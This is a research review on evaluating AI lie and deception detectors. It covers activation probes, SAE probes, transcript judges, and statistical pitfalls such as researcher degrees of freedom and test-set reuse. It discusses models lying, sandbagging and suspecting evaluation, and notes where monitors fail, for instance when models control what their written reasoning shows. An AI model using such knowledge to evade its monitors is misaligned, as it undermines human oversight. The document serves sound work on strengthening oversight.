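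Evidence from a third company, OpenAI, is also favorable. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained an SAE with 512,000 features for GPT-4o and tested it on content moderation, factual accuracy and the sentiment of film reviews. Max-pooled SAE probes beat probes on raw activations, as at Anthropic. But the raw-activation probes they describe either read the last token or took the maximum of each entry across tokens, so this baseline may have had the same handicap. They recommend SAE probes only when little computing power is available during monitoring. Otherwise, they found it better to show the model the passage, ask whether it contains, say, violence, and probe the resulting activations.

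*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey that covers several of these studies, argues that the positive and negative results need not conflict, because the studies use different features, classifiers, baselines and pooling methods (ways of combining tokens). It cautions against attributing the disagreement to pooling alone.

Defenders of SAEs also argue that classification is the wrong test, because training a probe requires knowing what to label, while an SAE may reveal something nobody had thought of. For example, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues noticed from a question-mark feature that all the questions in their training data were harmless. They fixed the data before comparing the probes, which presumably helped the dense probe as well.

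Bricken and colleagues found a feature for academic formatting that pushed their classifier toward rating a prompt harmless. They added phrases that activate it, such as a request for a 150-word abstract, to 300 harmful prompts. Both the SAE classifier and the raw-activation classifier then rated almost all of them harmless. Phrases the team found through the raw activations, such as "Thanks so much for your help!", were far less effective.

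But the baseline may have been too weak here as well. The team looked for those phrases by checking which texts activated single entries of the activation vector, and single entries rarely mean much alone. Kantamneni and colleagues instead ran a whole dense probe, trained to tell AI-written from human text, over 2.8 million tokens of other text. It reacted most strongly to punctuation, which revealed a flaw in the training data, where the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop. The dense probe was enough to find the flaw, but an SAE feature had led them to it first. Published descriptions of SAE features also make such searches easier, and an SAE can separate several suspicious patterns, while a dense probe gives only one direction to inspect.

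### SAE probes in 2026

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, made the same comparison for lie detection. They trained probes for Gemma 2 27B on a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four parts of Liars' Bench. Logistic regression averaged an AUROC of 0.50 with dense activations and 0.48 with SAE features. Both scores are close to chance, and any two methods that fail completely would score about the same, so this result is weak evidence that the two are equally good.

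Moustafa and colleagues also trained probes on half of each test set and tested them on the other half. These probes averaged 0.77 with either kind of input. This is better evidence that the two inputs are about equal, but it covers only one layer, and the team ran no significance tests.

An SAE probe can score well even if the SAE has learned very little. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that probes stayed accurate when core parts of the SAE kept their random starting values throughout training. When an SAE has tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. A paper that credits a good score to an SAE's learned features therefore needs a partly random SAE as one of its baselines.

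Newer kinds of SAE have not clearly outperformed older ones. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that its new design scored 0.004 lower in AUROC than the standard kind across 113 labelled tasks on a small model, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.007 lower. However, that design had a different main purpose.

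### Better instructions for the Apollo probe

A new detector can also use an old method with better training data. Natarajan and colleagues kept the Apollo probe's basic method but replaced the instructions to be honest or deceptive in its training data, because the wording of those instructions had affected performance far more than anything else they varied. They wrote 57 new pairs of instructions. Some described particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure, and others reworded the contrast between honesty and dishonesty.

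They then compared the resulting probes on ten datasets with Gemma 2 9B. The original instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement, chosen on a small validation set, reached 0.721, a gain of 0.032. When the team picked the best deception-specific probe for each dataset, the average rose to 0.797, a gain of 0.108 over the original instructions.

The larger number, which the team calls a ceiling, is harder to interpret because they chose each probe by its score on the same dataset they used to report the gain. Nearly a third of it also comes from one dataset, the part of MASK that covers facts the model knows, where AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697. Since 0.374 is well below chance, random guessing would already have improved on the old probe by 0.126.

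The team checked whether the matching was more than luck. They split each dataset in half, picked the best probe on one half and ranked the probes on the other. The chosen probe also came first on the second half in 45% of trials, compared with the 6% expected by chance. They also generated test sets for 16 known types of deception, and the probe designed for each type beat the original in 12 of them. These checks support the claim that different probes suit different types of deception. Natarajan and colleagues go further and say that the ceiling seems achievable when the type of deception is known in advance, but neither check measures how much of the 0.108 would remain.

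Cooney and colleagues re-tested the idea by training the Apollo probe on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied data. On Cooney and colleagues' own set of lies told on instruction, the retrained probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the original probe. Across the 32 models in their results, accuracy rose on 10, stayed level on 3 and fell on 19. It fell from 0.77 to 0.73 on Gemma 2 9B, the model on which Natarajan and colleagues had found their gains. It rose from 0.84 to 0.87 on Llama 3.3 70B, for which the Apollo probe was designed.

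This result counts against using the new data as a general upgrade, but it doesn't test the claim about matched probes, because Cooney and colleagues' test mixes many motives for lying and they did not match a probe to each motive. The result is more relevant to the modest gain of 0.032 for a single all-purpose probe. It doesn't directly contradict that gain, since one team measured balanced accuracy and the other measured AUROC.

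### What the activations add

A simpler baseline for any internal-signal detector uses only the model's outputs. Cooney and colleagues tested the Unrelated Questions detector, which relies on yes-or-no probabilities, against a version they built to read the activations at the same answers. The activation version had a median balanced accuracy of 0.76, compared with 0.81 for the original, and was worse on 17 of 20 models.

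The activation version may have done worse, even though the activations at those answers help produce the probabilities, because it has to find the useful part among thousands of numbers per question, while the original gets one number that is already closely tied to the answer. The activation version also had less tuning, since the team fixed its layer in advance at 80% of the model's depth but searched over layers for their main probes. Some of the 0.05 could therefore come from the difference in tuning, this time in favor of the simpler method.

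A second model that reads the transcript is an even stronger baseline. In the test of lies told on instruction, Cooney and colleagues gave their judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, each model's reasoning and answer but not the instruction to lie. The judge beat both the Apollo probe and Did-You-Lie on 27 of 32 models, tied with the better of them on one and lost on four. Those four were Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, none of which writes out its reasoning before answering. On Llama 3.3 70B, the judge scored 0.53 and the Apollo probe 0.84. Studies that rely on that model therefore make probes look more necessary than they are for most of the models tested here.

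The judge's task was easier because nobody had told the models to hide their intentions in their reasoning. Cooney and colleagues expect judges may do worse as models get better at controlling what they write there.

The clearest argument for probes is that they save computing power. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that probes for detecting conversations with potentially serious consequences averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on unfamiliar data, about as good as medium-sized language models that read the text. The probes needed far less computing power, as long as the activations were already available. The study doesn't establish whether activations reveal anything that the text does not. In preliminary tests on harmful prompts, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that probes outperformed GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini, but those models are weak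 judges by the standards of late 2026.

Some results favor internal access. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) describes a system that stops AI agents early when they are likely to fail. On a simulated shopping task, it saved 41.6% with an activation probe and 9.9% with a monitor that used only the agent's visible behaviour. Adding the behavioural measures to the probe did not improve the results further. However, the behavioural monitor used a handful of measures that take little compute, so the gap might be much smaller with a language model reading the agent's log.

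Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, examined where a monitor's success comes from. Their monitors had to predict whether a user's hint, or an instruction hidden in a tool's output, had changed a model's answer. The team trained some monitors on the model's state as it gave the answer, and others on the state of the same model processing an altered copy of the conversation. The altered copy was a paraphrase, the same words packed into a single message, or the original with an extra system prompt.

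| AUROC | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversation | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Extra system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Answer margin only | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The original state was consistently the best, but it beat the strongest altered copy by at most 0.014. This suggests that an auditor with the exact transcript and a copy of the model could recover nearly all of the signal later, without having saved the original activations. The comparison doesn't show that text alone would be enough, because all of these monitors use the model's internals.

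The bottom row is a much simpler baseline, the answer margin, which measures how strongly the model preferred the answer it gave over the alternative. On Qwen3 32B it came within 0.01 of the full monitor. Oldfield and colleagues found that on prompts where paraphrasing changed the model's behaviour, the answer margin did less well and the original state had a larger advantage over the altered copies. Reporting only the average would largely hide this difference.

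## Counting the choices made while building a detector

A new detector can beat a strong baseline on sound data by chance. Building a detector involves many small choices, and when a team tries several versions and reports the best, the reported score reflects luck as well as any real improvement. The baseline is usually tried in fewer versions, so luck inflates its score less.

### Four choices in a psychology lab

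Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, named these decisions researcher degrees of freedom. They had 20 undergraduates listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or a control song. According to their analysis, the Beatles song made people nearly a year and a half younger by date of birth. The data were real and the result was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce one like it less than 5% of the time. They got it by exploiting ordinary choices about how to collect and analyse data.

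They then simulated thousands of experiments on random numbers, where any significant result is a false positive. A single test planned in advance gives a false positive 5% of the time.

| Freedom used | False positives |
|---|---|
| Choose between two related outcomes or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first 20 show nothing | 7.7% |
| Control for gender or not | 11.7% |
| Drop one of three conditions or not | 12.6% |
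| All four | 60.7% |

The last figure is so high because each choice of outcome can be combined with each choice of conditions, and every combination is another chance to find something.

Researchers can inflate a result without searching for one on purpose, as Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths*. They may run only one analysis but choose it after seeing the data. Suppose a team notices that its probe does badly on very short replies and drops them, reasoning that five words are too few to judge. If the probe had failed on long replies instead, the team might have cut those to 200 tokens for an equally good reason. In either case the team ran one analysis and can truthfully say it didn't search for a good result, but its decision depended on the data and could only help the probe.

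### Ten choices in one probe

A detector involves more decisions than most psychology experiments, and most of the options are easy to defend.

| Choice | What speaks for the options |
|---|---|
| Layer | Middle layers often separate concepts well; late layers are closer to the words the model will produce |
| Token position | The last token of the prompt allows a warning before the answer; the answer's own tokens cover the lie itself |
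| Pooling | An average smooths out noisy tokens; a maximum catches one false sentence in a long reply |
| Classifier | A difference of averages has almost nothing to tune; a small neural network can find patterns that a linear probe misses |
| Regularisation (a penalty on large weights) | A strong penalty limits fitting to noise; a weak one keeps faint signals |
| Training prompts | Plain instructions to lie are easy to label; varied scenarios are closer to real use |
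| Data filters | Dropping refusals and unclear answers removes doubtful labels; keeping them shows how the detector copes with them |
| Metric | AUROC needs no threshold; recall at 1% false alarms is closer to how an alarm works |
| Threshold | Ordinary chats are plentiful; harmless replies from the intended setting give a more accurate false-alarm rate |
| Random seed | Nothing favors one seed over another |

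*Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds three choices to this list: the training algorithm, when to stop training, and how to divide the data into training and test sets.

### The best of 320 useless detectors

How much can luck add? Take a detector that is no better than guessing, so its true AUROC is 0.5, and test it on m lies and n honest answers. The standard error, which measures how far the score typically strays from the truth by chance, is

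standard error = √[ (m + n + 1) / (12 × m × n) ]

With 100 of each, this is √(201/120,000), or about 0.041. A single useless detector will therefore usually score between 0.42 and 0.58.

Now suppose the team tries 32 layers, 5 token positions and 2 classifiers, which makes 320 variants. If their scores were independent, the highest would be expected to be about 2.9 standard errors above the average, at 0.5 + 2.9 × 0.041, or about 0.62. That might look like a weak but real signal. Twelve times as many variants would raise the expected best score only to about 0.65. Enlarging the test set has a bigger effect. With 1,000 lies and 1,000 honest answers, the expected best score among 320 variants would fall to about 0.54.

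Real variants are not independent, because they score the same answers and neighbouring layers have similar activations. Suppose the scores of any two variants have a correlation of r. The expected best is then

0.5 + √(1 − r) × 2.9 × 0.041

The factor √(1 − r) appears because luck shared by all the variants raises or lowers them together, so it adds nothing to the gain from picking the best one. The expected best falls to 0.56 with r = 0.75 and to 0.54 with r = 0.9.

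Picking the best variant can't explain an AUROC of 0.95 on this test set. That score is eleven standard errors above chance, and the best of a billion independent useless variants would be expected to reach only about 0.75. Gelman and Loken likewise expect little trouble in their own field when real differences and samples are large and measurements are precise.

Luck can produce a claim of gain much more easily. Suppose all 320 variants have a true AUROC of 0.80, each measured with a standard error of about 0.03, and their scores have a correlation of 0.9. The best variant would score about 0.83 on average. If the team compares it with an equally good rival run at one fixed setting, the paper will on average report a gain of 0.03 that doesn't exist.

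The usual protection is to choose the variant on separate data. Natarajan and colleagues did this for their gain of 0.032, using 150 replies that they never reused to pick the all-purpose probe. Cooney and colleagues tuned their detectors on 3,000 replies and tested them on about 5,000 others, with different questions and instructions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes ten probes for detecting whether a model suspects it is being tested. Its team chose each probe's layer using held-out data from the base model and fixed that layer before scoring the model organism. This protection works as long as test scores don't influence later choices.

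Simmons and colleagues also asked for disclosure, which takes almost no effort. Their rules require authors to list every variable they collected, report every condition, including failed ones, and give the results with any excluded data put back. For a detector, that would mean publishing all 320 scores. Readers could then see whether layers near the one with the reported 0.83 have similar scores or much lower ones.

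### How far real scores move

The calculation above assumes that the choices make no real difference, but many do. In the experiment with 2,000 versions of the Apollo probe, Natarajan and colleagues found that the wording of the instructions to be honest or deceptive accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC on Gemma 2 9B. The layer accounted for 2.7%, the facts used in training for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. These shares depend on which options the team tried. It tested dozens of wordings but only three layers (20, 25 and 31), and the layer could easily have accounted for more of the variation if the range had been wider.

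In another experiment, the choice of tokens strongly affected probe performance. One researcher trained probes on Apollo Research's roleplaying data and tested them on 912 of its sandbagging replies, using Llama 3.2 3B. A probe that averaged activations over the whole reply had an AUROC of 0.221, meaning it tended to rank honest replies as more deceptive than dishonest ones. A second probe, which averaged only the last four tokens, scored 0.577. The researcher then replaced every reply with the same short sentence stating the chosen answer. This raised the first probe's AUROC by 0.207 and lowered the second's by 0.192.

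Two people asking whether the reply format hurts the probe could therefore have reached opposite conclusions. The researcher chose the comparison before running it on this model, which makes after-the-fact selection less of a worry. But the fixed sentence also removed the model's reasoning, so the cause of the change is unclear.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that probes for spontaneous deception did poorly at the last token of the prompt. Probes trained on the response tokens did very well, even when applied to instructed deception. The signal is probably not yet present at the end of the prompt, in which case the choice of token determines whether a probe has a signal to detect.

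The wording of a single question can also matter. Cooney and colleagues tried two alternatives to the question behind their Did-You-Lie probe, asking whether the model had been honest or whether its answer was truthful. The small drop in the median, from 0.82 to 0.79 with either wording, hides larger differences on individual models:

| Balanced accuracy | "Did you lie?" | "Honest?" | "Truthful?" |
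|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

At least one alternative question beat the original on 12 of the 30 models. A team that worked only with Gemma 2 9B could have changed the question and reported a gain of 0.09, while the same change would have lowered the result on DeepSeek-V3.2 by 0.09. Choosing the best question for each model would have raised the average across all 30 only from 0.81 to 0.82, so the freedom to choose a question is much more of a concern in a paper that tests one or two models.

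How a team divides its data can matter even more. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of truth probes, reports results for a probe meant to detect whether a model has been instructed to deceive. The probe's AUROC was 0.989 to 1.000 when the team divided the data row by row, and 0.66 to 0.95 when it kept whole episodes and instruction wordings out of the training data. In a related test, which trained on four wordings and tested on a fifth, AUROC ranged from 0.404 to 1.000, depending on the wording and the layer. Dividing by row is a common default, and a reader who sees only a score of 0.99 can't tell how much the score depends on it.

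### The dead salmon test

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. The scan measured so many spots that some would seem to respond by chance, and the analysis did not correct for that.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on model internals needs a similar check. The tester takes a network of the same design, replaces its learned weights with random ones, and runs the whole analysis again. Repeating this with B random networks gives a p-value, a measure of how easily networks that have learned nothing match the result:

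p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If the real model beats all 20 random networks, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one random network matches it, p is 2/21, or about 0.095. Random networks need no training, so the check takes little compute even for large models.

The paper tried this on BERT, an early language model, with probes for whether a film review is positive. Every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from 100 random versions of BERT at the usual 5% level, so at least five of the random versions did as well at each layer. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random versions.

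Random networks do well because their activations still depend on the words. "Terrible" and "wonderful" produce different vectors in any network, and a probe can learn to tell them apart. In a third experiment, the team used probes on Pythia-160M, a small language model, to predict where named places are. The word vectors that enter the first layer accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones.

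A detector that fails this test can still be useful. If a lie probe scored 0.80 on a trained model and 0.79 on copies with random weights, it would still flag the same cases, but a simple text classifier could probably flag them too. The scores would no longer support the claim that the probe had found a sign of lying in the model's own computation. Passing the test also doesn't rule out shortcuts that a trained model represents better than a random one, such as the presence of an instruction to deceive.

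The paper goes further and treats any finding about a model's internals as a statistical estimate, which can go wrong in four ways:

- The estimate may vary with the seed, the sample or the settings.
- Even the best explanation of the chosen kind, such as the best linear probe, may fit badly.
- Several incompatible explanations may fit equally well.
- The quantity measured may not be the one in the claim.

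More data and proper corrections help with the first problem but not with the third, which the paper describes as the deepest. For a detector, the third problem means that two probes can tie on the test set while relying on different features, and then disagree on new data. The paper argues that a test of usefulness can also produce spurious findings ("dead salmons") if it has no random control and no margin of error, in answer to researchers who would say that a detector only has to be useful.

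Shuffling the labels, another control on the paper's list, can remove the need to guess how correlated the variants are in the best-of-320 calculation. The team assigns "lie" and "honest" at random, repeats its entire search and records the best score, many times over. These scores show how well the best of these 320 overlapping variants can do by chance. Each shuffle has to include the full search, because the best of 320 real scores would tend to beat a single shuffled score even if none of the variants detected lying.

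### Writing the plan down first

Preregistration removes many of these freedoms because researchers publish a time-stamped plan before they collect data, and readers can check the paper against it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for studies that treat AI agents like human participants. In it, researchers specify the exact model version, the full prompts, the rules for excluding answers, the main outcome and the rule for interpreting it.

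Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. Vaccaro considers ordinary machine learning benchmarks less prone to such variation because their test sets and metrics are fixed. Detector research is more prone to it because teams often build their own test data and choose among several metrics.

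Preregistration has already prevented at least one claim of gain for an internal-signal detector. *Not One Belief* (2026) predicted that a probe would be better than a model's stated confidence at telling whether the model's answer was still right after a user argued for a wrong one. The probe led by 0.06, but the margin of error included zero and the result fell short of the threshold set in advance. The paper reports this as a failure and labels nearly everything else in it exploratory.

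A more elaborate example is Chen (2026), *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, which concerns descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. To grade a description, a language model looks at passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks fit the description. Chen looked for rules that could do this without reading the description, and put a dagger beside every analysis chosen after seeing the data. One such rule, which compares the number of marks in a passage with the highest number in the same batch, had a balanced accuracy of 0.905. Chen then froze the rule and preregistered a test on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. A second rule fell from 0.924 to 0.913.

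Both rules lost very little, as expected with a large effect and a large sample. But those features all came from GPT-2. On 27 batches from a Gemma model, the first rule's lead was too uncertain to confirm, and the second rule did worse than the language models. Freezing a rule protects against lucky selection, but the rule may still work well on only one source of data.

A plan also doesn't prevent mistakes. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) covers five experiments on deception by language models, four of them preregistered. Its appendix lists the deviations and corrections. One analysis had matched records from the wrong conditions, so the team reran it and withdrew an earlier conclusion. The team also warns readers not to treat the result of the one experiment that wasn't preregistered as confirmatory.

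One objection to preregistration is that it is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because anyone can rerun it. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it easier to search through versions, and that rerunning the published code repeats only the version the authors chose to publish. Another objection is that any single planned version is arbitrary. Vaccaro replies that a team can register a range of versions and a rule for combining their results.

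### Registering for the next model

The hardest objection to preregistration to answer is that the data already exist. In a clinical trial, nobody can look at the results before the patients have taken the drug, but a detector team can download a model, try 320 probes and then register the best one. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to disclose what they tried before registering, but that depends on their honesty and memory.

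In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose registering the full procedure and a list of eligible model families, then running the test on the first eligible model released afterwards. Researchers can't tune the procedure on that model because it doesn't exist yet when they register.

They tested the idea on studies that use language models to label data, with 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings. In one task, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-written, and the right answer was always no. In the other, they judged which of two days of eating had fewer calories, and the later day should have been the right answer about half the time. A combination counted as a "hack" if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the later day at least 53% of the time.

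Moving to the next model removed 17 of 23 hacks in the first task (73.9%) and 32 of 44 in the second (72.7%). Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own test, in which 6 of 7 hacks disappeared on the next model.

The calorie result is less impressive than it looks. Each percentage comes from about 100 pairs of days, and a fair coin lands heads at least 53 times in 100 about 31% of the time, so many of the hacks may have been luck. About a quarter of the usable results in this task reached 53%, so if each model's result were unrelated to the previous one's, roughly three quarters of the hacks would have disappeared anyway. That still counts in the protocol's favor, since it needs to remove lucky results.

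Moving to the next model worked less well against a persistent bias. The prompt with worked examples reached 53% on 8 of the 17 models with usable results, including several in a row, and the move removed only 3 of those 8 hacks.

A detector team could follow the same protocol by fixing its recipe, such as a layer at 60% of the model's depth, and training a new probe on the next eligible model. The average wait in the study was 14.5 days, but that counts releases from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI whose activations outsiders can't read. The wait for a suitable model with downloadable weights could differ. Using a new model would remove any advantage from tuning the layer or the seed to the old one. A shortcut in the test data would probably carry over to the new model, much as the worked examples did, unless the team also registered new data.

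## Reusing the same test set

Most detector teams test on data they already have, and they usually test more than once. The first test is fair if the team settles on a detector before seeing any test results and the test set is a random sample of the cases the detector is meant for. Luck can still push the score up or down, but it doesn't favor either direction.

A second score on the same test set is less reliable if the first score influenced the detector. Suppose a probe misses several lies about money, so the team adds financial examples to the training data and the score rises from 0.80 to 0.83. The probe may have become better at detecting lies in general, or it may only suit these test questions better. After fifty rounds of such changes, the score can be well above what the probe would get on fresh data. The best-of-320 calculation applies only to a fixed list of variants, and the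 overestimate can be much larger when a team uses earlier scores to design new detectors.

### A vote among random guesses

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from the standard guarantee for a fixed list. If a team chooses k classifiers before anyone scores them on n test examples, then

chance that any accuracy is off by more than ε ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives a margin that holds for all k classifiers at once with 95% confidence:

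ε = √[ ln(40k) / (2n) ]

With 500 test examples, the margin of error is 6 percentage points for one classifier, 9 for a hundred and 13 for a million. It is of order √(log k / n) for k classifiers and n test examples, so it grows slowly as a fixed list of classifiers gets longer.

Blum and Hardt then describe an attack that needs no skill at the task, only a service that scores submissions and keeps the labels secret:

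1. Submit k lists of random yes-or-no answers and note the scores.
2. Throw away the lists that got less than half right.
3. For each test example, take the majority answer among the remaining lists, and submit the result.

On 500 examples, a random list typically gets within about 2 points of half right. The lists that survive the second step agree with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, by just under 2 points on average. One such list is nearly worthless, but the vote combines hundreds of tiny advantages. These are approximate expected accuracies:

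| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote | Majority vote on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 60% | 50% |
| 500 | 57% | 71% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 79% | 50% |

The vote's false gain is of order √(k / n), which grows far faster with k than √(log k / n). The guarantee still holds for the thousand random lists. The larger false gain comes entirely from the last submission, the only one that depends on earlier scores.

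Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 12,000 simulated labels, 4,000 of which counted towards the public score. They reported scores to five decimal places, as the machine learning competition website Kaggle did. The final list of guesses scored clearly better than chance on the public labels, but got about half of the other 8,000 right.

Hardly anyone would seriously use this attack, but Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that it resembles the common practice of combining whichever models scored well. A detector team uses a mild version of it when it averages the probes from the layers that scored best on the test set.

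### Revealing less of each score

The attack works because the service reveals small differences between scores. Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reveals a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of 2 points, submissions that score 80%, 81%, 78%, 84% and 85% would get the replies 80%, 80%, 80%, 84% and 84%. The submitter would not learn that the second attempt was slightly better than the first or that the third was worse.

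The reported score can rise by a full margin only a limited number of times before it reaches 100%, so even a very long series of submissions reveals little about the labels. Blum and Hardt prove that, for k submissions and n test examples, the error of the best reported score is at most of order (log(kn) / n)^⅓, no matter how someone chooses the submissions. This bound is weak for a small test set. With 500 examples and 100 submissions, the expression is about 0.28, not counting a constant factor.

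Their experiments are more encouraging. They used a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, equal to one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. This margin is small because both are scored on the same examples. Suppose two detectors each get about 80% of 400 answers right and differ on only 20, where the new one is right on 14 and the old one on 6. The new one leads by 2 points, which exceeds the margin of 1.1 points. With separate sets of 400 answers, the standard error would have been about 2.8 points. Under an attack strengthened to target this version of the Ladder, its error stayed within what chance would produce for a list of submissions fixed in advance. It also ranked 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle photo competition in nearly the same order as Kaggle's own scoring.

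But the Ladder hides too much for research. A team testing whether removing one component hurts its probe would get the same reply whether the score fell by 1 point or 20. The team also couldn't publish the scores of all its failed variants, which readers need to judge how much of the best score is due to luck.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a reusable holdout, a test set that people can consult many times. Researchers can use the training data freely but can reach the holdout only through a program called Thresholdout. If a probe scores 0.91 on the training data and 0.90 on the holdout, the program only confirms that the two scores are close. If the probe scores 0.96 and 0.88, the program reports the holdout score with random noise added.

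The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics about a group without exposing any one member. If changing a single test example barely affects the program's replies, researchers can't tune a detector to that example. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how this reduces the size of the test set needed. For m questions fixed in advance, the test set needs to grow only with log m. If people choose their questions after seeing exact answers to earlier ones, it may have to grow in proportion to m. A simple method that adds noise to every answer reduces this to roughly √m.

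The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that most of them don't reveal overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes a rival method, stresses this limit, since the number of bad hypotheses Thresholdout can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size.

### New photographs for old benchmarks

If real researchers behaved like the attacker, every popular test set would soon be useless. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether this had happened to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used to test image classifiers for almost ten years. They built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could, taking pictures from the same sources and period and giving the annotators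 the same instructions.

Every classifier did worse on the new photographs, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, which undid about five years of progress. But the ranking hardly changed. The old number one came third and the old number four came first, both with 72.2%. The new accuracies also followed the old ones closely:

new ImageNet accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

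Two models that scored 78% and 80% on the old test set would score about 66.4% and 68.6% on the new one, so the lead would grow slightly, from 2 points to 2.2. On CIFAR-10, leads grew by a factor of 1.69. Adaptive overfitting should have shrunk leads, because later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test set and should have lost more.

The drop seems to come mainly from slightly harder photographs. Recht and colleagues made three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled pictures. The sets differed in how many annotators had agreed that a picture showed the object. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the new set that best matched its level of agreement, but 2.1 points higher on the set with the most agreement. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they can't exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every model's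 accuracy by about the same amount.

If detectors behave like these classifiers, a detector's reported gain over others may be more likely to replicate than its reported score. A probe's score could fall from 0.95 to 0.85 on a new test set while its lead over other detectors stays the same.

### The hidden half of Kaggle's test sets

Kaggle allows a cleaner check because it splits each test set in two, usually at random. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition and on the private part only at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, found surprisingly little overfitting across 120 Kaggle competitions. Dwork and colleagues had earlier cited these competitions as clear evidence that reusing a test set causes overfitting.

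The most popular competition scored by accuracy had 35,247 submissions, and its public and private scores were almost identical. Across the 34 competitions scored this way, even the top tenth of submissions usually lost less than 1 point from public to private score. The four largest competitions showed some signs of overfitting, since the gaps between public and private scores were harder to explain by chance for the top submissions than for each team's first attempt, but the gaps were small. Results were similar for 40 competitions scored by AUROC, although Roelofs and colleagues had no error bars for those.

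Five accuracy competitions had larger gaps. One had a non-random split, and three had a public or private part with only 90, 100 or 209 examples. The fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues don't count these as cases of adaptive overfitting, because tiny test sets also make scores noisy. They suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

The more recent *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) reports a larger average difference between public and private scores, 5 to 10% of the range of public scores. This doesn't contradict the earlier result. The average ignores the direction of each difference, so ordinary noise increases it, and it includes competitions where the private data came from a later period. In one of these, contestants forecast Walmart's sales, and many multiplied their forecasts by a factor such as 1.03 because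 it improved the public score. Then the sales trend changed, and some of the public top 100 fell sharply. Another large gap came from a brain-tumour competition with about 310 samples, where the scores were nearly indistinguishable from random guessing.

### Similar models and small searches

Test sets may stay reliable for so long partly because people submit similar models. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs and counted how often both were right or both were wrong on the same picture. On average, this was true of 85% of pictures, compared with the 62% expected if the models' mistakes were independent. When two models make nearly the same mistakes, a test set is unlikely to favor one over the other by chance.

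The general formula for a fixed list of models allows only about 550 to be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures with 95% confidence that every measured accuracy is within 1 point of the truth. Mania and colleagues instead used an exact calculation for models that are right on 75.6% of pictures, the average for the 66 classifiers, which allows about 257,000. Accounting for the measured similarity between the models raises that number about fourfold. Blum and Hardt offer another explanation, which is that researchers are following the Ladder without knowing it if they only check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best.

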